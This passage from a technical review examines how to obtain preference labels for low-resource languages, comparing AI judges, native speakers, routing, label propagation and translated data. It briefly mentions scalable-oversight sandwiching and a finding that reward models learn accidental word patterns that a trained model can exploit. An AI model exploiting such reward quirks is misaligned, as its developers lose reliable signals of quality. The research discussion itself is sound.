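The models also gave higher scores to the standard English version of a response than to the rewritten version, even when the prompt was in African American Language. Reinforcement learning with such a reward model would push a chatbot towards standard English whichever variety the user wrote in.

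But the models may have been reacting to awkward text as well as to dialect. African American Language speakers who checked one set of the rewriting rules rated the resulting text only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions. On these pairs, six models preferred standard English, nine preferred African American Language and two had no clear preference. The texts came mostly from social media and had no prompts, so they weren't typical input for a reward model. Still, the mixed result suggests that the bias against rewritten text may not extend to text written by people.

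It's also unclear which variety a judge should prefer. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot using that variety less trustworthy than one using standard English. Users may differ on whether they want a chatbot to answer in their own variety. Matched texts can't resolve this because they don't record what speakers prefer.

### One response or two

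MENLO, Meta's dataset in 47 language varieties, includes labels from native speakers, which most of these tests lack. At least three people rated each of its 6,423 pairs of responses. Whitehouse and colleagues kept 1,766 pairs for testing and used the labels to check whether a change in the judging format made AI judges more accurate or only changed their scores.

In every version, the judge gave each response a score from 1 to 5. The response with the higher score won, and equal scores counted as a tie. The versions differed only in whether the judge saw the responses one at a time or together. The table shows how often the judge's result (win, loss or tie) matched the result from people's ratings.

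| AI judge | One response at a time | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 41.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.2% | 59.1% |
| o3 | 45.1% | 58.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.4% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.9% | 50.5% |

Seeing both responses helped every judge by 10 to 18 percentage points. Comparing them may make small differences easier to notice. This agrees with what Watts and colleagues found in Indian languages, and in this test the one-response and two-response formats used the same responses and scale. Showing the judge three graded examples but only one response to score did little to improve its choice of winner.

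Detailed scoring rules, or rubrics, helped less, raising accuracy by an average of 2.5 points when judges saw one response and by about one point when they saw two. Writing good rubrics takes skilled people, so a small team with a fixed budget should switch to pairwise judging before writing rubrics.

The best of these judges was right on 59% of pairs. That is well above chance with three possible outcomes, but errors at that rate would make a set of preference labels very noisy.

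### Training a judge on native labels

Whitehouse and colleagues then trained two models as judges with reinforcement learning. The judge earned one point for each score that matched people's, half a point for each score that was one away, and another point for getting the winner or tie right. Suppose people gave reply A a 3 and reply B a 5. A judge that gave them 3 and 4 would earn 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 points, while one that gave them 4 and 4 would earn 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

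When the researchers rewarded near misses but gave no point for the winner, the smaller judge's accuracy on win, loss or tie was 51%, compared with 60% when they rewarded both. A judge can collect half points by staying near the middle of the scale, but this doesn't help it choose between two responses.

Training raised the accuracy of the larger model, Llama 4 Scout, from 56.3% to 62.6%, above any of the untrained commercial models. Whitehouse and colleagues describe its agreement with people as comparable to that of human annotators. But it still got the outcome wrong on 37% of pairs, so this doesn't make its preference labels as good as an expert's. The annotators' alpha of 0.84 measures agreement on scores, not how often two of them would have chosen the same winner.

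The judges were weakest on localized factuality (facts about the place where the user lives), and training the smaller judge hardly improved its performance there. Training on a few scores can't give a judge facts such as what people in Nepal prepare for a particular festival. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest giving judges access to search.

Accuracy also varied widely between languages, but most of the spread could be due to chance. After training, the smaller judge, Qwen3-4B, reached 82% in Turkish but only 38% in Bengali, with about 38 test pairs per variety. If its true accuracy were 60% everywhere, chance alone would typically produce a best result of about 78% among 47 varieties and a worst of about 42%. The Bengali figure is therefore weak evidence of a problem with Bengali in particular.

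Native labels were necessary for the improvement. When the researchers trained a judge on the English labels alone, it did worse across the 47 varieties than it had without training. But they used only about 95 training pairs per variety, which a language community with a few trained speakers could label. It is unknown whether 95 pairs would be enough for a language that the model handles poorly. MENLO mostly covers widely used languages, such as Turkish, Bengali and Swahili, and doesn't include Irish, Basque or Yoruba.

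### A Basque judge without Basque labels

In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) tried to train judges for Basque and Spanish without any native labels. They used language models to translate a collection of 100,000 English responses, with AI-written scores and feedback, into both languages. Then they trained several open models, including Latxa (a version of Llama adapted to Basque), to predict the scores.

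They tested the judges on two translated datasets. In the first, which resembled the training data, GPT-4o had written answers meant to deserve a particular score from 1 to 5, and that score counted as the right one. In the second, three people had scored each English response. The table shows how well the judges' scores for the Basque versions correlated with the right ones.

| Judge | Test like the training data | Test with people's scores |
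|---|---|---|
| Latxa 70B, before training | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Latxa 70B, after training | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.2, no extra training | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The trained Latxa beat GPT-5.2 on the first test but did worse on the second, so a developer's choice between them would depend on the test used. Training made Latxa better at predicting the scores GPT-4o had aimed for, but worse at predicting the scores people gave. Zubiaga and colleagues found that with each pass through the training data, the model gave more responses the top score. Training improved a smaller Latxa, with 8 billion parameters, on both tests, but on the second it still did worse than the larger model had done before training. The researchers recommend using a large model without further training when no training data resembles the task.

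When suitable data existed, training in every language improved the small judges. Their average correlation on the Basque version of the first test was 0.57 before training, 0.64 after training on English, 0.72 after training on Basque and 0.77 after training on English, Spanish and Basque together. Starting from a model already trained in Basque also helped. Latxa trained on the English data reached 0.76, while an ordinary Llama trained on the Basque translation reached 0.72. A team with little money might therefore do better to start from a model that already writes the language well than to translate a large set of judging examples.

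Scoring instructions worked better in English than in Basque or Spanish on the first test, but not on the second. Together with Mehrabi and colleagues' opposite results for Gemma and Aya, this suggests that developers should try both English and non-English instructions on each new judge and task.

No Basque speaker scored the responses in either test. Professional translators corrected the Basque in the first test, but the second used machine translations and reused the scores people had given the English originals. A response that was fluent in English but stilted in Basque would have kept its high score, and a judge that marked it down for the bad Basque would have been counted as wrong.

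## Experiments that combine people with AI

A project with only a few native-speaker experts can save them for the pairs that an AI judge is likely to get wrong, or use the AI to help learners and other less qualified people judge better. Nearly all the experiments on either approach used English, where AI judges are strongest.

### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

Routing means letting an AI label most pairs and sending the rest to people. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a way to find an AI's likely mistakes using only its own labels:

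1. GPT-4o labels every pair, following a description of the task and a few examples.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores both responses in every pair.
3. A program takes the score of the response GPT-4o chose, subtracts the score of the one it rejected, and sorts the pairs by this gap. A large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data. A negative gap means that the reward model favours the response GPT-4o rejected.
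4. The program reverses the labels with the most negative gaps without asking anyone. People label the pairs that come next.
5. A new reward model trains on people's labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels with large positive gaps. The program leaves out many of the doubtful ones in between.
6. After several rounds, the last reward model labels the whole dataset.

Xu and colleagues tested this on two English datasets that people had already labelled, HH-RLHF (conversations with an assistant) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). With human labels for only 6% of the conversation pairs, accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. With human labels for 7% of the summary pairs, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Using the same number of human labels on randomly chosen conversations raised accuracy only about a sixteenth as much. When the researchers ran the rounds without human labels,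 accuracy stayed at about 75%.

The result for conversations is surprisingly high. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) reports that people agree with each other on only about 63% of pairs in HH-RLHF. If their mistakes are independent, each person is right on about 76% of pairs, so even a perfect judge would match only about 76% of one person's labels. Xu and colleagues' test labels were therefore probably much cleaner than raw labels, and teams that collect new labels shouldn't expect the same gain.

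Experiments on reducing human labelling often collect no new human labels. *ActiveDPO* (2025) also chooses which pairs people should label, but it used a reward model trained on older human labels, instead of people, to label new responses from its models.

### Mistakes that fit the pattern

Xu and colleagues' method looks for labels that don't fit the pattern, so it can miss consistent mistakes. Judge B in the earlier example was nearly always right about content but mislabelled 82 of the 100 pairs that differed mainly in wording, enough to teach a reward model to favour translated wording. The 82 wrong labels would then fit the pattern, and few would reach an expert. The 18 correct ones would look like mistakes, and the program might reverse some of them without human review.

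To catch bad judges, the method has people review a small sample of the AI's most clear-cut labels, less than 0.1% of the data. Judge B would probably pass, because most of those pairs would differ in content. Repeating people's labels might help more. If experts confirmed all 18 correct labels and each counted four times, they would carry the weight of 72 labels against the 82 wrong ones, and later rounds might start to uncover the wrong ones. This would work only if the program sent those 18 pairs to experts instead of reversing them.

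An AI's scores are also a less reliable guide to difficulty in low-resource languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* cites a study of nine languages in which GPT-4 tended to give higher scores when people disagreed, especially in languages with less data or a non-Latin script. Zhou, Resck and colleagues similarly found that AI judges gave higher scores to texts they were less certain about. A response could therefore win by a wide margin partly because the AI understood it badly, and so never reach an expert.

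Automatic translation scores would be a weak basis for routing too. Li, Ali and colleagues compared such scores with over 12,700 human ratings in 11 language pairs from sub-Saharan Africa (*Evaluating WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submissions on the SSA-MTE African Challenge Set*). For most scoring systems, the correlation with the human ratings was below 0.4.

A project can send experts some random pairs and some that differ mainly in wording, regardless of how confident the AI is. Routing then saves fewer expert labels, but without these checks the project can't tell whether the AI's confident labels are right.

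### How many people should judge each pair

Another option is to have people judge every pair and use AI only to decide how many people judge each one. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) tested this with 94 people in the United States and 100 prompts, each with two responses. Some people read the responses and others heard a synthetic voice speak them. About nine people in each group rated each response from 1 to 100, and GPT-4o rated it ten times.

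People agreed with each other more when GPT-4o's ratings of the two responses were further apart. A single person's rating matched the whole panel's choice of winner on 76% to 78% of prompts where the AI's gap was widest, but on only 49% to 52% where it was narrowest, which is no better than chance. Broukhim and colleagues suggest using two raters when the gap exceeds a threshold and three otherwise.

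| | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| AI rating gap above which two raters are enough | 23 points | 9 points |
| Correlation between AI gap and human agreement | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Reliability of one rater | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Reliability of about nine raters | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Reliability here is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses and not from the raters or chance. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has

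reliability = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

For text, this gives 0.39 with two raters and 0.49 with three. The suggested numbers of raters are therefore a compromise with cost, and a team that wanted highly reliable labels would need many more.

Using two raters instead of three on prompts with a wide gap cuts the cost of rating those prompts by a third. If half the prompts qualified, the total saving would be a sixth. In a low-resource language, a misleading AI would do less harm here than in routing, because at least two native speakers would still judge every pair. But these thresholds come from English-speaking raters, so they would have to be set again, which requires several native speakers to rate the same sample of pairs.

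The comparison of text with audio also matters for languages such as Rohingya, where few native speakers can read the answers. Readers and listeners preferred the same response on only 53 of the 100 prompts. Listeners' labels may therefore be a poor guide to which written answer is better, although these responses were written for reading and people might react differently to natural speech.

### Spreading a few hundred labels

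Label propagation uses a small set of human labels to label a much larger set of pairs. Galatolo and Beloucif do this with a model's activations, the numbers that each of its layers computes while processing text. People first label up to 500 pairs. The model then processes each response together with its prompt, and a program saves the activations at the last word or word fragment, from layers near the middle of the model. Next, the program fits a linear probe, a simple formula that weights these numbers and adds them up:

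p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, and σ is the logistic function that also appears in DPO. Fitting chooses the weights w and the constant b so that p is high for preferred responses and low for rejected ones. The program then calculates p for both responses in each of up to 50,000 unlabelled pairs and marks the response with the higher p as preferred. DPO or a similar method then trains the language model on these newly labelled pairs.

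The table shows how often three ways of labelling matched the original labels in English datasets. The methods in the first two columns use the same small model, Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Small model as a judge | Probe on the small model | 14-billion model as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 49.6% | 57.7% | 47.2% |
| Nectar | 49.8% | 75.3% | 89.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 50.2% | 62.1% | 71.2% |

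The small model was useless as a judge, but its activations contained information about which response people preferred, which a probe could extract. The larger model was a better judge than the probe on two of the three datasets, so a team that can run a large model should compare the two methods before choosing.

With 500 human labels, DPO on the propagated labels beat DPO on the human labels alone for four of five models. Galatolo and Beloucif found that DPO on human labels alone needed between 1,000 and 2,500 of them to catch up, so propagation made each label about as useful as two to five in this test. With IPO, a relative of DPO that tolerates noisy labels better, propagating 500 labels sometimes worked as well as using 50,000 original ones. An AI judge decided nearly all these comparisons, though a small check with four human annotators supported the general pattern.

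Galatolo and Beloucif also studied aligned models, which developers had already trained on other people's preferences. On standard datasets, this training moved the activations of preferred and rejected responses further apart. But on PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people with many different backgrounds, the two sets of activations were distinct in the original Llama 3.2 1B and much less distinct, or not distinct at all, in the aligned version. The researchers conclude that aligned models are poor judges for people whose preferences differ from those used in training.

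The evidence for this conclusion is indirect because it comes from distances between groups of activations, not from how often an aligned model picks the response that a particular community prefers. A team could test the conclusion with few resources by fitting one probe to a model's original version and another to its aligned version, then comparing both probes' predictions with native speakers' labels that were not used to fit either probe.

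How well this works in low-resource languages is mostly unknown. Probes matched people's preferences 65% to 69% of the time in seven languages with plenty of text, such as German and Japanese. For African languages, the researchers tested only whether a probe could tell positive texts from negative ones. It was right more than 70% of the time in most languages but only 58% to 60% in Amharic. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to the Amharic script, but a shortage of Amharic in the training data could also explain it.

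A probe can only detect differences that affect the model's activations. If a model processes *moilligh síos* and *maolaigh ar do luas* in much the same way, training the probe on labels from Irish experts won't make it score the natural phrase higher. Even if the activations differ, a random sample may contain too few such pairs, so a team may do better to choose some deliberately and set a few aside for testing.

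### The pull of a suggestion

Some projects show a person the AI's verdict and ask her to approve or correct it. Seeing the verdict can pull her own judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect in English with 410 crowdworkers. In the main experiment, people chose which of 20 themes applied to each of 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccines. Five people tagged each quote. Some groups saw themes suggested by GPT-4, and one saw no suggestions.

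| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's tags that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's tags that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the majority's tags | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per annotation | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The suggestions made GPT-4 look much more accurate, even though its tags stayed the same. They also made people more confident but no faster, although an extra question about the suggestions may explain some of the added time. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI didn't prevent the effect. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, since people failed simple comprehension checks about equally often with and without suggestions.

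Some of the change may have been an improvement, since people can overlook one of 20 themes and a suggestion may remind them of it. Schroeder and colleagues didn't compare the tags with experts' tags, so they can't say which set was better. But the suggestions clearly changed the results. People working alone applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to four quotes, while people who saw suggestions as text applied it to 19.

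Annotators have less to overlook when choosing between two responses, so suggestions may have a smaller effect on preference labels. But even a moderate effect could make the labels much less accurate. Suppose a native speaker working alone is right on 90% of wording pairs, while Judge B is right on 18%. If she accepts B's verdict without thinking on half the pairs and judges the rest herself, her accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 54%. Her agreement with B rises from 24% to 62%, which makes B look much more accurate than it is.

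A project can record the person's own choice before showing her the AI's. It then has an independent label and can see how often she changes her mind. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing the AI's confidence or several alternatives might also reduce its influence. They note that domain experts may resist suggestions better than crowdworkers, but their experiment didn't test this.

An AI can also review people's work and flag possible mistakes. In *Trust but check* (2026), Belay, Ademtew and colleagues had an AI audit human translations into African languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* argues, however, that AI judges are unreliable at this task unless the prompt includes examples. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a project that checks translated manuals for farm machinery, warns that reviewers may skim whatever the AI doesn't flag. Most of its alerts in Finnish were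 false, and each one took up reviewers' time.

### People who correct AI text

People can also edit the AI's text, as the Icelandic volunteers did. Using each edit as a preference label assumes that the edited version is better. In *Evaluating Native-Speaker Preferences on Machine Translation and Post-Edits for Five African Languages*, El Oirghi, Gwadabe and Carpuat (2026) tested that assumption with machine translations that Wikipedia editors had corrected. Three native speakers per language compared the two versions without knowing which was which.

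Native speakers preferred the unedited machine translation in 86% of cases in Zulu, 62% in Igbo and a majority in Swahili, but in only 27% in Yoruba and about 4% in Hausa. Labels that assumed the edited version was better would have been mostly wrong in three of the five languages. The native speakers agreed well with each other in Zulu, Igbo and Hausa, with a Fleiss' kappa of at least 0.70, but less in Swahili, where it was 0.37.

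Fluency was the most common reason for a preference. In Zulu, Igbo and Swahili, the edits often made the text less natural or left out information. The Wikipedia editors may have had aims other than faithful translation, and some may not have known both languages well. El Oirghi and colleagues also picked only pairs in which both versions had fairly good automatic scores, which left out the bad translations that editors could have improved most. Experts who edit carefully for a preference project would probably do better, but it should still have other native speakers compare some of the edits with the originals.

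An automatic check wouldn't have revealed the problem. In the full collection these examples came from, the average quality scores of edited and unedited translations differed by no more than 0.02 in any language.

Projects that generate data with AI often ask a native speaker to check only a sample. In *Synthetic Data Generation Pipeline for Low-Resource Swahili Sentiment Analysis*, Gyamfi, Kondoro and colleagues (2026) had AI models write Swahili texts and judge their quality. One native speaker agreed with 81% of the sentiment labels in a sample. The researchers see this as evidence that the approach works in low-resource languages, but the speaker disagreed with nearly one label in five. If the rest of the dataset is similar, thousands of texts could have the wrong label despite the human check.

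### Scoring assisted non-experts against experts

AI safety researchers use an experiment called sandwiching to test whether AI help can make up for a lack of expertise. They choose a task that a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. Non-experts do the task with the model's help, and the researchers compare the result with expert work. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies this to people who want software but can't fully specify or check it. The goal is to help them get results closer to what an expert could get with the same model.

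In an early test, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people answered hard questions in English while chatting with an unreliable model. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that they did better than people alone or the model alone. This is encouraging for learners, but people checking answers in their own language can notice when the model's argument makes no sense. Someone who barely knows Irish is less able to check a model's claim that a phrase is natural.

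An experiment on preference labels would give the same pairs to learners alone, an AI alone, and learners with the AI's help, then score all three against native-speaker experts. Yoo and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which some learners had machine translations, but everyone else had a dictionary, so we can't tell from it whether the translations were better than no help. Scoring pairs that differ in content separately from pairs that differ in wording would show where the help worked.

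The kind of help a model gives also matters. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) suggests sandwiching when trained non-experts still label differently from experts. A model could explain difficult terms or point out flaws, but the latter can only lower ratings. The paper therefore proposes having two models debate the text. In a preference task, each model could argue for one response, so the labeller would hear both sides before choosing.

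Learners could check some of the model's arguments more easily than others. For example, they can look up the noun and the rule to check whether *faoiseamh* is masculine and therefore needs *é*, but they may find no dictionary entry that settles whether *moilligh síos* sounds translated. Translating the reply back into English wouldn't help much either. *INVAR-Agri* cites user studies in which back-translation raised people's confidence more than the quality of their translations.

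Sandwiching also requires a model that judges the language better than the people it helps. Models may not yet do so in some low-resource languages, or may do so for grammar but not for tone. In McInerney and colleagues' Irish test, neither the AI group's ranking nor the learner's matched the native speaker's more closely than chance would explain. A project would need to show that its AI judges Irish better than its learners do before expecting the AI to improve their labels.

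## Training experiments with substitute preferences

Researchers collect preference labels to train a better model, so a substitute could disagree with experts fairly often and still be good enough, depending on the kind of mistakes it makes.

### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Suppose native-speaker experts would prefer response B to response A with probability p, and a substitute reverses a share e of their labels at random. B then wins if the experts prefer B and the label survives, or if they prefer A and the substitute reverses it:

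observed preference for B = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If p is 80% and e is 20%, B wins 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 68% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model fitted to these labels would still put B ahead, but by 0.75 points instead of 1.39. The developer would also need more labels, because telling a 68% preference from an even split takes about 2.8 times as many as telling an 80% preference from one. If the substitute reverses 40% of labels, the observed preference shrinks to 56%, and detecting it takes 25 times as many labels as detecting the 80% preference.

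The error rate e can vary between kinds of pairs, and the better response stays ahead as long as e is below a half on each kind. Above a half, the order reverses. Judge B, the imaginary AI judge that mislabelled 82% of wording pairs, would turn an 80% preference for natural wording into a 31% one, so a model trained on its labels would learn to write translationese.

*Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* measured bias in a way that filters out many random errors. LLM judges compared a human text with a machine translation in both orders, on 200 examples in each of 30 languages. The researchers ignored verdicts that changed with the order and counted how many of the rest favoured the machine translation. The bias they found in low-resource languages is therefore mostly consistent, so extra labels can't average it away.

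Models may also be biased towards translated wording before any preference training. In *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026), most language models gave machine-translated Swedish sentences a higher probability than human alternatives. The largest, Gemma 12B, favoured the human wording over an obviously translated one only 58% of the time. Labels that reward translationese would strengthen this bias.

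Substitute labels work much better for faults that a program can detect. *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data* (2025) trained a model to translate English into Slovene, for which no preference data existed. Some of the rejected translations were incomplete or in the wrong language. For subtler differences, the study relied on COMET, an automatic score of translation quality. After DPO, the share of outputs with language or formatting errors fell from 12% to 0.8%. This doesn't show that the Slovene became more natural, because a sentence can be complete and in the right language and still sound translated.

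### A Norwegian model and its disfluent judge

Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, built a Norwegian chatbot without any Norwegian preference labels or example conversations. Bokmål, the written standard they used, has about 5 million users and plenty of ordinary text, but no set of instructions and answers written by native speakers. They trained the model in three stages:

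1. They started from NorMistral, an 11-billion-parameter model that Samuel and others had made in earlier work by training the multilingual model Mistral Nemo on a large amount of Norwegian text.
2. They trained it for one pass on 1,000 English conversations, which taught it to answer a user instead of continuing the user's text.
3. They gave it prompts machine-translated into Norwegian. The model wrote eight responses to each, an AI judge scored them from 1 to 10, and reinforcement learning made the better-scoring responses more likely.

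The judge was Mistral Nemo's own chatbot version, which writes poor Norwegian. To help it, the researchers showed it a human-written English answer to the same prompt. Its instructions covered correctness, style, safety, reasoning and length, but not fluency. However, a response in English could score no more than 2.

Training used each score only in relation to the other seven. The program subtracted the average of the eight scores from each one and divided the result by their standard deviation. If the scores were 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 9, the average would be 6, so the best response would get about +2.0, the worst about −1.3, and the three that scored 6 would get 0. The model learned only from text it had just written, which researchers call on-policy training.

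For comparison, Samuel and colleagues took the same model after the second stage and fine-tuned it on machine-translated answers from the same dataset. They then hired five native speakers, all master's students, and trained them to compare responses for fluency alone. The students judged 300 pairs each, which took 15 to 20 hours. The table shows how often the model in each row won, with a tie counting as half a win.

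| | Against fine-tuning on translations | Against Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy training | 67.5% | 91.8% |
| Fine-tuning on translations | – | 87.5% |

About a third of the comparisons between the two Norwegian models were ties, so the 67.5% means that raters preferred the on-policy model in about 51 of every 100 comparisons and the other model in about 16. Samuel and colleagues attribute most of the difference to occasional traces of translationese in the other model's text. The guidelines gave examples to look for, such as *gjøre en forskjell*, a literal copy of "make a difference".

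Under the guidelines, the raters also had to ignore accuracy, completeness and creativity. The result therefore shows that native speakers found the on-policy model's Norwegian more natural, but not that they preferred its answers overall. Samuel and colleagues used an AI judge to measure the general quality of the responses.

### Why the judge's bad Norwegian didn't spread

The judge only scored the eight responses and wrote no text for the model to imitate, so its mistakes about wording could affect training only if some responses were worded better than others. When all eight are fluent, a judge that can't tell good Norwegian from bad can still choose on content without doing any harm. The judge may have a very high error rate on wording, but it rarely has to choose between responses on that basis.

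To test this with other judges, Samuel and colleagues built an automatic fluency scorer. They trained it on learners' sentences paired with corrections, and on original sentences paired with versions machine-translated into English and back. On pairs where the five raters had a clear favourite, the scorer picked the same one 85.5% of the time, slightly more often than a single rater did (83.2%). The table shows its scores for eight judges and for the models they trained.

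| Judge | Judge's own fluency | Trained model's fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 39.0 | 93.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 43.2 | 93.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 50.7 | 92.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 92.9 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 67.0 | 92.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 70.9 | 92.1 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 83.4 | 94.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2 | 93.5 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.07. The model trained with the least fluent judge scored 54 points higher than that judge.

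Translated text hurt fluency more than bad judges did. During training, the on-policy model's fluency settled at about 93, while the model fine-tuned on translations became less fluent. Translation hurt even in the short second stage, where final fluency was 94.2 after one pass through the English conversations and 92.8 after four, but 91.0 after one pass through a Norwegian translation of them. When the researchers fine-tuned models on output from five translation systems, fluency ranged from 68.2 for the smallest system to 85.7 for the largest. A newer translator might narrow the gap further.

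The method requires a base model that already writes the language well. Samuel and colleagues note that on-policy training preserves fluency but can't teach it unless something rewards it. Suppose an Irish model wrote *moilligh síos* in half its replies and *maolaigh ar do luas* in the rest. The judge would often have to choose between them, and if it favored the literal *moilligh síos*, training would make that phrase more common.

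Many languages lack the text to build such a base model. Lecorvé and colleagues could collect only 13 million tokens (words or word fragments) of plain Wolof. When they added a stage of training on this text to an early version of their model, its average score across their tests fell from 0.35 to 0.30. Much of the available text may also be unsuitable. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) notes that a high share of web text is machine-translated, especially in languages with less data, and finds that translations from different source languages affect the models trained on them differently. A model trained on such text in Irish might write translationese even before it is trained on any judge's preferences.

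The judge must also understand the language, even if it can't write it. The eight judges scored between 86% and 92% on a Norwegian reading test. In a language that current models read badly, a judge's ratings could be close to random. The English reference answer would help the judge with a recipe or a maths problem, but less with a question about local customs, for which a good English answer may not exist.

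### Translated pairs and native preferences

Samuel and colleagues observe that most developers working on low-resource languages still use translated text. For preference data, the usual method is to translate an English prompt and both responses and keep the original preference label. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) did this with 3,000 examples from UltraFeedback, an English dataset, using a version of GPT-5 to translate them. The original labels came from GPT-4's scores, so no person judged the pairs in either language.

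DPO's loss depends on the difference between the two responses, so if translation makes both equally unnatural, training does little to reinforce the unnatural wording. The label becomes misleading when translation harms the better response more than the worse one. Some methods also train the model to imitate the preferred response directly, which brings back the problem that Samuel and colleagues found. One of these is CLO, which *Language Chain in Alignment* uses for comparison. CLO also labels the response in the target language as preferred and its English counterpart as rejected, which can teach a model not to switch to English without anyone having to judge the pair.

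Developers can remove bad translations before training, but the checks are often automatic. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) had a language model translate 200,000 preference examples into Hindi and kept 100,000 after filtering. An AI model rated the fluency of the translations. If that model favours translated wording, as AI models commonly do, it may pass the sentences that a Hindi speaker would reject.

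Fine-tuning on translations may also weaken a model's other abilities. After McInerney and colleagues fine-tuned their Irish model on machine-translated instructions and answers, it followed instructions better but translated worse. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 21.8 to 7.7 for English into Irish and from 22.3 to 11.7 for Irish into English. The study had no comparison model trained on instructions written by native speakers, so the translated text may not be the only cause.

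Another option is to train the reward model on English labels and use it for other languages. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of transfer with summaries in six languages, including Turkish and Vietnamese, and with chatbot conversations in three. In one test, a model wrote several responses and a reward model trained on human labels in another language picked the best. An AI judge preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary one from the same model 58.8% of the time, averaged over 30 language pairs. With a reward model trained on translated labels, the figure was 57.5%. In a smaller check, native or advanced speakers preferred the improved output in up to about 70% of cases.

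A reward model trained on labels in another language sometimes did better than one trained on labels in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that reward models learn accidental patterns, such as giving higher scores to certain words, which a model writing in the same language can exploit. They found only slight support for this. A simple formula based on which words a text contained explained 65% of the variation in reward models' scores for text in their training language and 63% for text in other languages.

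The small difference between 58.8% and 57.5% fits the Norwegian result. In both versions, the model wrote its own responses, and only the reward model was trained on translated text. Developers who must use translated labels may therefore lose less by training a reward model on them than by training the language model on the translated responses. But this may not hold for low-resource languages or other tasks, because all six languages have plenty of text and summaries depend heavily on content.

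*CARE* (Guo, Naous et al., 2025) provides the most direct comparison of native and translated preferences. It collected 3,490 questions, mostly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Nine native speakers (two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese) rated answers from nine models on a scale from 1 to 10. For each question, *CARE* paired the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated one. When other native speakers rated a sample, their scores agreed closely with the originals (alphas of 0.84 to 0.92).

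Models trained on these pairs did better on cultural questions than models trained on translations of UltraFeedback and another English dataset. The native data covered only 644 training questions in Arabic and 757 in Japanese, compared with about 2,000 and 13,000 translated pairs. The table shows average scores out of 10 before and after DPO on the native preferences.

| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
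|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that models that start with little cultural knowledge hardly improve. Mistral fits this pattern, but Llama started almost as low and gained the most in Chinese and Japanese, so something else about the models must also matter.

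These results favour native preferences, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from native judgement. The native data was about culture and the translated data was about general topics, so a model trained on the native data had also practised the kind of question in the test. A fairer experiment would train two models on the same questions and answers, one with native speakers' labels and the other with substitute labels. None of these studies did that. They also covered Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, which all have far more text than low-resource languages such as Irish or Wolof.

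### English preferences for a Wolof model

Lecorvé and colleagues trained their Wolof models on 233,804 preference pairs, about 98% of them in English and none in Wolof. The models had already learned Wolof from translated instructions and bilingual texts, and DPO on these pairs was meant to restore general skills such as following instructions. Using English pairs avoids exposing the models to more translated Wolof, but it may weaken the Wolof they have just learned.

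The table compares each model before and after this stage. Random answers would score 0, and the maximum score is 1.

| Parameters | All tests, before | All tests, after | Writing Wolof, before | Writing Wolof, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 8 billion | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 4 billion | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
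| 0.6 billion | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
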